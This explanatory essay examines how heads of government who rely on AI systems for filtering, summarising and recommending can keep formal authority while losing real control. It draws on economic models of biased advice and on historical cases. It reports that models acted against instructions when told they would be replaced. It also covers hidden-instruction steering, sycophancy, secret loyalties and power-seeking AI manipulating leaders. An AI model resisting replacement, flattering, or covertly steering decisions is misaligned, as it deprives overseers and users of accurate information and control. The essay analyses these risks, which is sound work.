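# How Rulers Who Depend on AI for Information and Judgment Can Lose Control

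## How a ruler can keep formal authority and lose control

Rulers rely on other people to gather, sort and interpret the information they use to make decisions. A ruler here is whoever has the final say in a state, whether dictator, president or prime minister. AI systems now do part of that work. Most of them are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. They search archives, summarize reports and draft recommendations for civil servants and intelligence agencies, and sometimes for rulers themselves. In October 2026, two senior members of US House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

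*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a slow loss of control in which the person at the top keeps signing papers, but whoever prepares them gradually comes to decide what gets signed. Public debate about losing control to AI tends to focus instead on a sudden break, in which a system escapes its operators or seizes something by force.

### A strike decided overnight

In a hypothetical case, a president has until morning to decide whether to bomb a neighbour's missile base. The neighbour has rolled its launchers out of storage, which could mean an attack or the usual spring exercise. About four thousand intercepted calls, satellite pictures and embassy cables have come in since noon, more than any president could read. An AI system does the first sorting and now also does much of the work that follows.

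Loss of control starts with which reports reach the ruler. If an AI system ranks incoming reports and the president's staff see only the top thirty, they will miss a cable ranked 212th in which a defence attaché notes that the same launchers came out in the same week last year. Nobody has hidden the cable, and anyone who thought to ask for it could have it in seconds. Niu explains that such software usually turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and passes on only the closest few. Readers cannot see what was left out. Niu compares this to Tang China, where emperors after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century had palace eunuchs carry urgent military papers because the regular bureaucracy was too slow. The eunuchs gradually gained a say in which papers went first, so they rarely needed to forge one. A famine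 report that reached the emperor after he had approved a campaign would come too late to affect that decision.

Next, thirty reports have to be condensed into one page. Two of them mention crews loading warheads, and one of those two relies on a source the agency has doubted before. The summary reads "multiple reports indicate loading", which is accurate but omits both the number of reports and the doubt about the source. Intelligence agencies have begun to automate this step. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, says the AI "coworkers" he plans for analysts will not do their thinking for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's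 own journal that gives only her personal view, Pfaff (2026) argues that generative AI already affects how analysts frame a problem, before they reach a conclusion, and that analysts under time pressure may accept its text uncritically.

The system then estimates the risk of an attack. Suppose the president has privately decided that a strike is justified only if an attack is more likely than not, and a fair reading of the evidence supports any probability from 35 to 65 percent. Without saying anything false, the system could report 60 percent if it were biased towards striking, or 40 percent if it were biased against it. Either figure would survive an inquiry, but the choice between them determines whether the president considers a strike justified.

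After the estimate, the AI gives the president three options: strike tonight, wait and absorb the first salvo, or give up the border province. It leaves out phoning the neighbour's chief of staff and moving the president's own aircraft out of range. The strike order is already drafted. Niu compares this step to the Ming court, where secretaries attached a proposed reply to each incoming document and the emperor approved it or wrote another in red ink. Because approving took one brushstroke and refusing meant working the whole matter out again, the draft in effect became the decision. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, similarly argues that when companies buy AI systems, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain control over the outcome even though managers keep the sign-off. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the point more generally, treating AI systems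 that structure the available choices as decision-makers in effect.

Suppose a president orders a strike on a base because an AI system recommended it, and a report the next morning confirms that the base was preparing to fire. If the same system wrote the report, the president's only evidence about the quality of its advice comes from the system itself, and the president will rely on that evidence when deciding whether to trust its next recommendation. AI is already commonly used to report to those higher up. For example, Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

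Niu found that between 2016 and 2024, countries with stronger and more digitised administrations tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, even after allowing for the growth of the AI sector. Niu suggests that capable bureaucracies absorb failures before outsiders can see them. They may also have fewer failures to begin with, and counts of recorded incidents cannot distinguish between these explanations.

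### Who decided?

Economists would call the ruler a principal, who delegates a task, and the adviser an agent, who carries it out. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The president held formal authority all night, but real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information. This happens because of information asymmetry, which means that the agent knows things the principal cannot easily check.

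"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", by Aghion and Tirole, models a principal who can always overrule her agent. She can also investigate the options herself, which takes time and effort, and if she learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. Often she learns nothing, and the projects all look identical to her even though at least one would be a disaster. If the agent then recommends one, it is rational for her to approve it as long as their interests overlap somewhat, because she does better that way than by guessing or doing nothing. Overload and urgency make this more common, as when a president has four thousand unread items at midnight.

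Losing real authority does not in itself harm a ruler. Aghion and Tirole remark that the president of a country really controls only a small number of the executive's decisions. They see a benefit as well as a drawback in this, because an agent who expects to get his way works harder at finding things out. The harm depends on the adviser's bias, which in this literature means the distance between what the adviser wants done (or, for a machine, what its outputs push towards) and what the ruler would want if fully informed. If the adviser has no bias, a ruler who approves everything it recommends gets good decisions with little effort.

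In the bad case, epistemic capture, an adviser whose aims differ from the ruler's shapes the ruler's picture of the facts and options so much that the ruler's decisions serve the adviser. A paper summarised on The Living Library, a digest of governance research, uses the phrase more loosely, for AI systems' hold over what a whole society takes to be true. Capture in the narrower sense, of one ruler by one adviser, can at least be tested for.

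*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference. The paper is about AI laboratories, but its definition also helps show what a captured ruler has lost. Control in this sense requires information, authority, independence and time. The president had plenty of authority but very little of the other three, and a missile strike cannot be reversed. According to the paper, organisations give control away one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it from them. Each step in the missile case was a delegation that somebody had sensible reasons to make.

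### Where an adviser's other aims come from

Human advisers' careers, friendships and grudges can bias their advice. An AI adviser's bias has three main sources, and the same system can have more than one.

One cause is misaligned training. Developers shape a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards the ones that score well. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and Niu stresses how easily the two can differ. For example, if the scorers like confident, fluent answers, training produces confidence and fluency whether or not the answers are right. The same process can produce a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the missile case, if developers had penalised the system for every attack it failed to predict but never for a false alarm, it would tend to raise false alarms even though nobody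 had chosen that.

Another is the interest of whoever owns or builds the system. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes three levels of control. The vendor sets the model's values in training, the customer writes instructions and arranges the workflow, and the user asks questions. Customers and users can work only within the limits the vendor has set. To test how tight those limits are, Park gave models 20 choices between two options and changed the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would change. One open model was much less able to change its recommendation after its values training than before, even when the new circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed whose interests the model ranked first. These were business scenarios, so the results are not evidence that any vendor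 is steering a state, but they do show that a vendor's priorities are built into the product and that better instructions will not remove them.

An owner could also do this on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might seize power with advanced AI, recommends that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group. A ruler who bought such a system would be taking advice from an AI that already served someone else.

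The remaining source is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. It can arise without any hidden goal. If people score agreeable answers higher during training, the model learns to agree with the view a user's question suggests. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a small test of this by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. The testers had a model answer two emails about regulating AI. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules, the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right, who worried about their cost. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's first reply supported strong regulation and its second opposed sweeping regulation, with "medium" confidence each time. The testers add that similar changes often made no difference. In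 *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a danger that leaders' own assumptions come back to them with the authority of objective analysis. A president who asks how soon the neighbour could fire will get a different answer from one who asks whether this is the spring exercise.

The effect of flattery is easy to overstate. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made 30 kinds of decision with advice from a measurably sycophantic model. On average, the advice moved them away from their initial leanings, though making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. The information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery, which most of the experts surveyed for the study had not predicted.

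"Capture" is also an awkward word for sycophancy, because a sycophantic system has no policy of its own to advance through the ruler's decisions. The ruler loses contact with the facts, possibly without anyone gaining. But an aide can take advantage of the sycophancy. In the AlgorithmWatch test, the answer followed the wording of the request, and in most governments an aide types the request. An aide who wants a strike and knows how the system responds can word the question to favor one, then present the answer as the machine's neutral finding.

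### Telling capture from bad advice and from influence

A ruler is captured when the advice would have been different if the adviser's aims had been different. Advisers are also often just wrong. An honest system might misread satellite pictures and recommend a disastrous strike, and the president would be badly advised but not captured. Errors that all lean one way don't prove capture either, since a system can overrate every threat merely because its data are old.

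Advisers can influence a ruler's decisions without taking control of them. A defence minister who argues openly for a strike, in front of colleagues who disagree, is doing the job, and the president knows where the minister stands and can discount the advice accordingly. Relying heavily on an expert is also normal, but AI complicates it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a human expert's fallibility is easier to detect, and that people can partly reconstruct a human expert's reasoning. An opaque system with a strong record can look infallible even when it has missed something relevant.

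To call a ruler captured, one would have to observe both that the ruler's decisions shift with the adviser's aims and that they would change if the ruler had independent information. If the decisions follow the adviser's aims but the ruler would decide the same way after reading everything, the ruler has been persuaded or doesn't much mind which option wins. If better information would correct the ruler's errors but those errors are unrelated to the adviser's aims, the ruler is ignorant or unlucky.

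In an experiment, an AI adviser can fairly easily steer people who still make the final choice themselves. Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday choices such as buying a fitness tracker, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. The hidden instruction raised the odds of preferring the worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight. The experimenters could see this effect because they controlled the adviser's aim and had designed one option to be best, so they knew roughly what an informed person would pick. Between 76 and 87 percent of the people with a slanted adviser still called it helpful. A ruler's satisfaction with an adviser is therefore very weak evidence against capture.

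Researchers can't randomly assign a president different advisers and rerun the same decision, so outside the laboratory the signs of capture are indirect. For example, a government might switch AI suppliers and change its view of a neighbour that has done nothing new, or reverse a decision as soon as a second channel of information opens. Niu proposes checking the paperwork for symptoms such as evidence that is harder to trace, fewer options at the moment of decision, and weaker routes for objection. These symptoms show that a ruler is exposed to capture, but they can also be present when the adviser has no bias.

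### What each kind of evidence can establish

Because a direct experiment is impossible, the evidence has to come from several partial sources. Economists' models of advice work out how far a rational ruler will follow a biased adviser, given assumptions about what each of them knows and wants. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) applies this approach to AI. These models don't show whether real rulers fit the assumptions. Historical records describe real rulers, some of them ruined by what their officials told them or withheld, but those advisers were human, and the most successful deceptions may never have been recorded.

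Experiments on people can prove that advice causes a change in belief or choice, but the participants are mostly ordinary adults with little at stake. The results may not apply to a head of government, who has staff, rivals and a lot of practice at distrusting people. Tests of AI systems can detect slant, flattery or deception, but they don't show whether anyone in power would act on it. Records of leaders' use of AI show that a ruler consults a chatbot, but almost never what the ruler would have done without it.

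There is even less evidence on two disputed questions. The first is whether an AI system seeking power would find it easier to manipulate a leader than to seize power directly, for example by hacking or force. There are no cases to study, so researchers have to rely on scenarios and expert judgement, which can expose the assumptions behind each answer but cannot settle which is right. The second is whether a free press and an opposition protect democracies by giving leaders information the AI adviser does not control. Comparisons between regimes provide some evidence, but nearly all the data come from before rulers had AI advisers. Trials of safeguards address more practical questions, such as whether a second adviser, or a log of what the ranking left out, would have got the attaché's cable in front of the president.

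## Theory: what a better-informed adviser can do to a decision-maker

Economists have studied biased advisers since the early 1980s, mostly with small mathematical models in which an adviser knows something that a decision-maker has to act on. By convention, the decision-maker is "she" and the adviser is "he". She reasons well, knows the odds, and in most of the models knows the direction of his bias. She still loses by the arrangement, and loses most when she has misjudged his bias.

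### Why a careful ruler stops checking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a ruler (the principal) who has learned nothing approves whatever her adviser (the agent) recommends. She chooses how hard to investigate for herself. B is what she gains from the option that suits her best, e is the chance that the adviser has found out which options are any good, and α is the share of B she can expect when he gets his favourite. If she investigates successfully, she gets all of B. If she learns nothing, she gets αB when he has a recommendation and zero when he has none, an average of αeB. Successful investigation is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her.

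Suppose α is 0.8, so that his favourite is worth 80 percent of hers on average. If he finds the answer half the time, a successful investigation of her own is worth 0.6B. If he finds it 95 percent of the time, the same investigation is worth 0.24B. His loyalty and the stakes are the same in both cases, but she has less than half as much reason to check him in the second, so it is rational for a ruler to check less as her adviser improves.

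All of this depends on α, though, which she has to guess. If the true value is 0.2, finding out for herself is worth 0.81B, but she is making only the effort that would be right if it were worth 0.24B.

The adviser also has reasons to keep the decision-maker from learning more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he decides, before anyone investigates, whether to share background that would make her own inquiries easier. He gains from sharing only if the fraction of his private benefit that he would still get under her choice exceeds his chance of being informed and getting his way. An adviser who has the answer 95 percent of the time would therefore gain only if her preferred option gave him more than 95 percent of the benefit he gets from his own. So the better informed he is, the less likely he is to share. By contrast, an adviser who holds the formal right to decide always gains from a better-informed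 boss in the basic model.

Losing some control can benefit a boss, because agents make more effort when left alone. Aghion and Tirole find that this extra effort is worth enough for a boss to take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise. A promise not to interfere would have the same effect without the extra hires, but nobody would believe it. A more able adviser is not always more useful, however. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect, a problem familiar to rulers who have had to choose between able officials and loyal ones.

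The decision-maker rubber-stamps the adviser's proposals only if α is positive, meaning that his favourite is on average better for her than doing nothing. If his favourite were harmful on average and she knew it, she would refuse everything she couldn't check. When the facts are verifiable, she can also refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't one of the disastrous ones.

### Advice that nobody can verify

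In that model the ruler learns either everything or nothing. Real advisers usually tell a ruler something, and she has to work out how much of it to believe. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an informed person can credibly tell someone with different aims when lying carries no direct penalty and the listener cannot verify the claim, a situation economists call cheap talk. They found that the adviser can reveal only a range in which the truth lies, never the exact figure.

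Suppose a ruler has to decide how much to raise defence spending, and the right increase depends on how dangerous a neighbouring country has become. She knows only that the right increase is between 0 and 1 percent of national income, with every value equally likely. Her adviser knows the exact figure, but has friends in the arms industry and would always like 0.1 percentage points more than the right amount. She knows about this bias. Her loss is the square of the error in percentage points, so missing by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and missing by 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16. Without advice she would choose 0.5, and her expected loss would be one twelfth, or about 0.083.

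The decision-maker can't simply believe the adviser's numbers. If she did, he would report 0.5 when the right figure was 0.4 and get what he wanted. She could anticipate this and subtract 0.1, but then he would report 0.6, she would subtract 0.2, and so on until his numbers meant nothing.

She can still believe the adviser if he says only "low" or "high", as long as "low" means below 0.3. She responds to each word by picking the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right increase is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. If the right figure is lower he prefers "low", and if it is higher he prefers "high", so he tells the truth in both cases. If she had drawn the line at 0.5, he would sometimes lie. With a right figure of 0.45 he would want 0.55, so he would say "high", because 0.55 is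 closer to the 0.75 she would choose after "high" than to the 0.25 she would choose after "low".

With the line at 0.3, her expected loss falls from 0.083 to about 0.031. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from "high", which covers everything from 0.3 to 1. The adviser's own expected loss, measured against the outcome he prefers, is 0.041. It would be only 0.01 if she could trust him to report the exact figure, so he would gain from proving his honesty, but he has no way to do so.

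A smaller bias lets the adviser say more. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so with a bias of 0.05 he can use three words. With a bias of 0.25 or more he can use only one, which is the same as silence. The best she can hope for from such talk is 0.031. Krishna and Morgan (1999) point out in *A Model of Expertise* that it is also always stable for the adviser to babble and the ruler to ignore him, since neither gains by changing alone.

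### When handing over the decision is rational

The ruler could let the adviser set the figure. He would set it 0.1 too high every time, and her loss would be 0.1 squared, or 0.01, about a third of what she loses by taking his advice and deciding herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better by handing control to a better-informed agent than by asking him for advice, so long as the conflict between their aims isn't too large compared with her uncertainty.

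In the defence example, the decision-maker does better by letting the adviser decide than by deciding without his information, as long as his bias is below about 0.29. This is true even between 0.25 and 0.29, where he can't tell her anything she would believe.

Dessein finds that a ruler who hands a decision to an adviser is usually worse off if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict between their aims is extreme. An adviser who may be refused proposes what he expects her to accept, so his proposal reflects less of what he knows.

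*Accept or Reject* models a principal who has to approve or refuse a project. When she has no information of her own and finds the agent's cheap talk persuasive, the outcome is the same as if she had let the agent decide. A president who knows nothing about the neighbour's launchers, and who finds the adviser persuasive enough to act on his word, will strike whenever he recommends it, even though she keeps the right to refuse.

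*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* reverses Dessein's ranking for some degrees of bias. In those cases, a minister is better off keeping the decision than giving it to a junior official, provided she hears from the junior only through a senior official biased in the opposite direction. The senior's filtering makes the junior more willing to reveal information.

These results assume that she knows the adviser's bias. Suppose it is actually 0.5 but she still believes it is 0.1. If she has handed over the decision, he overspends by 0.5 each time and her loss is 0.25, three times what she would lose by deciding without advice. If she has kept the decision and asks for "low" or "high", he always answers "high". Even when no increase is needed, he wants 0.5, which is closer to the 0.65 she spends after "high" than to the 0.15 she spends after "low". She therefore spends 0.65 whatever the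 facts are and loses about 0.106 on average.

| What the ruler does | Expected loss if the bias is 0.1, as she believes | Expected loss if the bias is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decides blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asks for "low" or "high", then decides | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| Lets the adviser decide | 0.010 | 0.250 |

Compared with handing the decision over, keeping it loses her 0.021 when she is right about the adviser and gains her 0.144 when she is wrong. If she keeps interpreting his two words the same way, the two choices break even when she thinks the chance of the large hidden bias is about one in eight. A ruler who is 90 percent sure of her adviser would therefore hand over the decision, and on those odds she would be right to.

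She might catch him, because whenever the right figure is above 0.6 he wants more than 1.1, and an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would never ask for that much. But his lower requests look ordinary, so he can avoid giving himself away by never asking for more than 1.1, and her loss would still be about 0.19.

### Steering with true reports

An adviser whose aims are extreme and well known has very little influence through cheap talk. If he wants to strike a neighbouring country whatever the facts, he will always recommend it, and a president who knows this will ignore him. He can have much more influence, without saying anything false, if he chooses how the facts are gathered.

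*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Here, the president takes the judge's place. A strike is right if the neighbour is about to attack and wrong if not, and the two mistakes are equally bad, so she strikes if an attack is at least 50 percent likely. Based on what she knows tonight, the chance is 30 percent, so without further advice she doesn't strike.

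The adviser chooses a test. He has to report its result honestly, and she knows exactly how it works. He picks an alarm that always sounds when an attack is coming, and also sounds three times in seven when none is. Over 100 such nights, the neighbour is about to attack on 30, and the alarm sounds on all of them. It also sounds on 30 of the other 70. An alarm therefore means a 50 percent chance of attack, which is just enough for her to strike. She strikes on 60 nights out of 100, whereas with a perfect test she would strike on 30.

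She has reasoned correctly, and she knows that attacks come on 30 nights and that she strikes on 60. Yet she gains nothing from the test, and the adviser gets all the value of the information. Without the test she would have been wrong on the 30 nights when the neighbour attacked, and with it she is wrong on the 30 nights with a false alarm.

The adviser can get the president to strike on at most 60 nights in 100, which is the starting probability of an attack (30 percent) divided by her threshold (50 percent). If she required 75 percent, he could get her to strike on at most 40. To reach 40, he would have to choose a better test, one that gives 10 false alarms instead of 30 and still catches every real attack. A ruler who can commit to a stricter standard than she would otherwise use therefore gets better information from a biased adviser. She doesn't need a second source, but the adviser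 must believe she will keep to the standard.

The result requires the adviser to choose the test before he knows the answer and then report whatever it shows. People can seldom commit themselves to that. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports from a body that can come under pressure, such as a central bank. With some probability the bank publishes its official findings, and otherwise it releases whatever message the leader wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is the special case in which the report is fully credible because the bank always publishes its official findings.

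### Asking a second adviser

The usual remedy for a biased adviser is to consult someone else too. In Krishna and Morgan's model, two advisers who both know the truth speak one after the other in front of the ruler. If both are biased in the same direction, she gains nothing from hearing the more biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, she always gains by hearing both, even when neither alone could have told her anything she would believe. An adviser who wants more spending has no reason to correct a colleague who slightly overstates the threat, but one who wants less spending will object. The ruler can therefore trust a claim more when the adviser with the most reason to dispute it does not.

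A like-minded second adviser can even do harm. In one of their examples, the two advisers want the ruler's decision to be 0.025 and 0.111 higher than is best for her. If she asks both, she may learn only which of four ranges the truth is in, with the top range covering about two thirds of the scale, and her loss is 0.025. If she asked only the more loyal adviser, the four ranges could be much more even and her loss would be 0.008.

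Krishna and Morgan find that a decision-maker learns nothing from two opposed advisers if both are extremists. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that opposed advisers may reveal everything if the debate goes on long enough for rebuttals.

It also matters whether the advisers know about each other. Krishna and Morgan remark that a ruler surely gains from a second opinion when neither adviser knows that she is asking the other. Suppose the ruler in the defence example adds an adviser who always wants 0.1 too little. Alone, he can credibly tell her only whether the right figure is above or below 0.7. If she asks both advisers and neither knows about the other, she learns whether the figure is below 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.7, or above 0.7. Her loss drops from 0.031 to just under 0.01, which is about what she would lose by handing the decision to either of them, and she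 still makes the decision herself.

*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about like-minded advisers. In its model, a second expert can help the principal even if he is as biased as the first or more so, and she prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. This is because she can commit beforehand to how she will use the advice, including some unpredictability. Asking someone who disagrees is sound practice for a ruler who simply reacts to what she hears, but a ruler who can commit has more options. Few heads of government can commit to much in a crisis, so Krishna and Morgan's model is probably more realistic.

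### A flatterer and a perfect reasoner

A flatterer's reports depend on what the ruler already seems to think, so her loss depends little on how far the flatterer's aims differ from hers. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of flattery and simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user's slight suspicion can grow into a firm false belief, because the chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's view and the chatbot then agrees with the stronger view. Restricting the chatbot to true statements does not prevent this, because it can still select the facts that confirm what the user suspects.

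An adviser can mislead a decision-maker with true facts alone. Suppose a president asks a chatbot whether a neighbouring country is planning an attack. If it is, 60 percent of intelligence reports will point to an attack, and if it isn't, 40 percent will. She starts at even odds, and the neighbour is in fact harmless. Ten reports picked at random would typically include four that point to an attack and six that don't, which would lower her estimate of the chance of an attack to about 31 percent. But her first question happens to sound worried, and the chatbot passes on only reports that point to an attack. Each report is genuine and raises her odds by half, so she is at 88 percent after five and 98 percent after ten. If her first question had sounded relaxed, the same system could have made her just as sure that the neighbour was harmless.

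Her reasoning is sound given her belief that the reports are a fair sample. If she were certain that the chatbot was filtering them, she would give a confirming report no weight, because she would have received one whether or not she was right. Most rulers would be somewhere in between, suspecting some flattery without knowing how much.

A simulation like this shows that careful reasoning is not enough protection against such spirals. It can't show how often they happen, and in Schwardmann's experiment information usually prevailed over flattery. Finding out how flattering current systems are requires measurement.

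### Does an AI adviser fit the models?

Apart from the flatterer, the advisers in these models have definite goals and pursue them sensibly. A trained AI system may not want anything, but Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the economics applies anyway, whether a person or another AI system is delegating. They cite simulated tests in which AI models that had learned they were about to be replaced acted against their instructions. The misbehaviour disappeared only when there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat to the model. The tests were artificial, but the same pattern would be awkward for a ruler, because the system's bias would stay near zero through years of routine work and become large on a few questions, such as whether to replace it.

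There is firmer evidence for steady biases of a more mundane kind. Park measures a system's bias by how often it recommends the same option when the question is framed neutrally and either option is defensible. He then uses a standard measure of distance between probability distributions to calculate how far its behaviour would have to move before it switched sides. The distance is 0.51 for a system that picks the option 90 percent of the time, 1.61 at 99 percent, and 2.76 at 99.9 percent. Two systems that look almost equally firm can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to shift. He also expects firmness to vary with the kind of decision, so a ruler would need to know the system's bias on the question in front of her, and its general reputation for balance would be of little use.

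The cheap-talk model fits a machine badly in one respect. In the model, the adviser can convey only coarse reports such as "low" or "high" because he adjusts what he says to how the ruler reads it. Suppose instead that training makes a system's every estimate 0.1 too high, and that the system doesn't adjust to its reader. Once the ruler knows about the error, she can subtract it and get the exact figure. A fixed and known slant is therefore much less harmful in a machine than in a person. The slant becomes a problem if she doesn't know it or if it responds to her. Continued training on users' reactions could produce such a response without anyone planning it. If developers favour versions whose advice people follow, they may keep a version that overstates by enough to offset the discount users usually apply.

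The case for tolerating a loss of control is also weaker with an AI system. Unlike the agents in Aghion and Tirole's model, it presumably doesn't work less hard when its user often rejects its advice. If so, a ruler can check its advice as much as her time allows without reducing its effort, and being overloaded brings her no benefit.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion may fit AI better than it fits people, because it requires an adviser to fix his method in advance and stick to it. A trained system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are set before the president asks her question. The rule by which software ranks incoming cables and the level of evidence at which it raises an alarm are also set in advance. Whoever chooses these settings can take the adviser's role, and the system will apply them more reliably than any official would. Park calls this stacked delegation,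 since whoever relies on the system also relies on its vendor.

The ruler therefore needs to know the adviser's bias, and here she has some advantages over a ruler with human advisers. A human adviser gives her one answer per crisis, whereas she can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, change the name of the country, or test it on past cases where the right answer is now clear. In the defence example, a handful of past cases would distinguish a bias of 0.5 from one of 0.1. Even without knowing the right answers, she could notice that the adviser's requests averaged 1.0 when an adviser with the bias she assumed would average 0.6, and ten or so decisions would usually be enough.

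Testing works only if the system behaves in the test as it would in a real crisis. Rauba and colleagues use the economic term adverse selection for cases where an agent's true type stays hidden until after the principal has taken it on. They conclude that a ruler in that position needs tests that can distinguish superficial from robust alignment. A bias that appears only under threat won't appear in a calm test. Past crises also make poor tests for a system that learned from books about them. If the vendor later replaces the model, the earlier test results describe a system no longer in use.

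Logs can record every document an AI system received and every answer it gave, a record no ruler has ever had of a human adviser. The logs are less useful for learning why it gave those answers. Rauba and colleagues note that people can read a system's weights but have great difficulty working out what they compute, and that a system usually composes its explanation for a decision afterwards. Officials also explain their decisions afterwards in memoirs, but colleagues who knew them can often say what they really wanted.

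A ruler who secretly asks two copies of the same system, each unaware of the other, gains nothing from the second if both have the same bias. A second opinion helped in the defence example because the two men drew their lines in different places, at 0.3 and 0.7. Two copies with the same bias both draw the line at 0.3, and her loss stays at 0.031 however many she asks. If her defence ministry, her intelligence agency and her own office all buy from one vendor, she can receive three reports that agree and learn no more than she would from one. The hawk and the dove in her cabinet may also be reading summaries from the same system.

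## The historical record: rulers misled by their own officials

An adviser who brings a dictator unwelcome news can lose his post, his freedom or his life, so he has a reason to keep quiet even if he wants exactly what the ruler wants. Most economic models of advice leave out this risk. People who fear a ruler say what is safe to say, so the ruler knows less as fear grows. This is the dictator's information problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe set out in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A ruler who can punish anyone cannot tell whether the people who praise her mean it, and punishing more of them makes their praise even less informative.

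Dictators know that their officials may mislead them, and look for ways around this. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) mentions opinion polls that only officials may read, and petition systems through which citizens complain to the state without hearing one another. The ruler wants to learn how angry people are without letting them learn how many others share their anger. East Germany's leaders failed to see the unrest coming in 1989, as did Tunisia's before the Arab Spring.

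### Why a ruler may want a worse adviser

Dictators often end up surrounded by mediocre people, and vanity is the usual explanation. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) offers another that applies even to rulers who aren't vain. When plotters offer a vizier, or chief minister, a reward for betraying the ruler, he has to judge whether the plot will succeed, because he faces the ruler's revenge if it fails. An able vizier can better tell which offers are safe, so he will accept a smaller bribe. Rulers therefore give up some competence to get loyalty, and weak rulers give up the most.

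*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2023), a later paper by the same economists, models this formally. In each period the ruler is either vulnerable to a challenger or safe, and she doesn't know which. She can pay for a defence that always saves her, or go without it and fall if she is vulnerable. Her vizier looks for signs of danger. He always sees them when she is vulnerable and sometimes when she is safe, and his competence is the share of safe periods he correctly recognises. When he sees danger, he can warn her and collect his wage, or tell her that all is well. If he says all is well and she falls, the challenger rewards him. If she survives because the signs were false, she punishes him.

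Suppose a ruler is vulnerable in 20 periods out of 100, and her punishment for betrayal would cost her vizier four times his wage. A perfect vizier sees danger only when it is real, so his silence always brings her down and he is never punished. He will betray her for any reward larger than his wage. A vizier who mistakes half of the safe periods for dangerous ones sees danger in 60 periods, but it is real in only 20 of them. If he stays silent, he has a one in three chance of the reward and a two in three chance of the punishment. He will therefore betray her only for a reward larger than 11 times his wage.

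The table also assumes that the challengers' offers average five times the wage and that small offers are more common than large ones. The formula comes from the paper, but the numbers are invented.

| Share of safe periods the vizier recognises | Reward needed to buy him (in wages) | Periods in which the ruler falls | Periods in which she pays for a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 16% | 4% |
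| 90% | 3 | 11% | 13% |
| 50% | 11 | 2% | 53% |
| 0% | 21 | 0.3% | 99% |

If losing power would be three times as bad for the ruler as paying for a defence, the 90 percent vizier is the best of the four for her. If it would be ten times as bad, perhaps because her successor would execute her, the 50 percent vizier is best. She chooses that vizier knowing that she will pay for a defence in more than half of all periods and that two thirds of that spending will be wasted.

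Harsher punishment would not solve her problem. If she doubles it, the price of the 50 percent vizier rises from 11 wages to 19, but the perfect vizier still costs only one, because he never backs a plot that fails. The 2011 paper notes more generally that any punishment depends on the dictator surviving to carry it out.

This is a small model. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of its creators calls it a "toy model", a kind of model that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise estimates or forecasts.

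### Repression and bad advice

In the 2023 model, the ruler's fear of losing power comes partly from her own past choices. Whoever wins a power struggle decides whether to repress the loser. Repression can delay the next challenge, because a new challenger then appears in the next period only with some probability instead of for certain. It also gives the ruler a permanent reputation for repression. Anyone who later defeats her will expect her to repress them if she returns to power, so they will repress her to prevent that.

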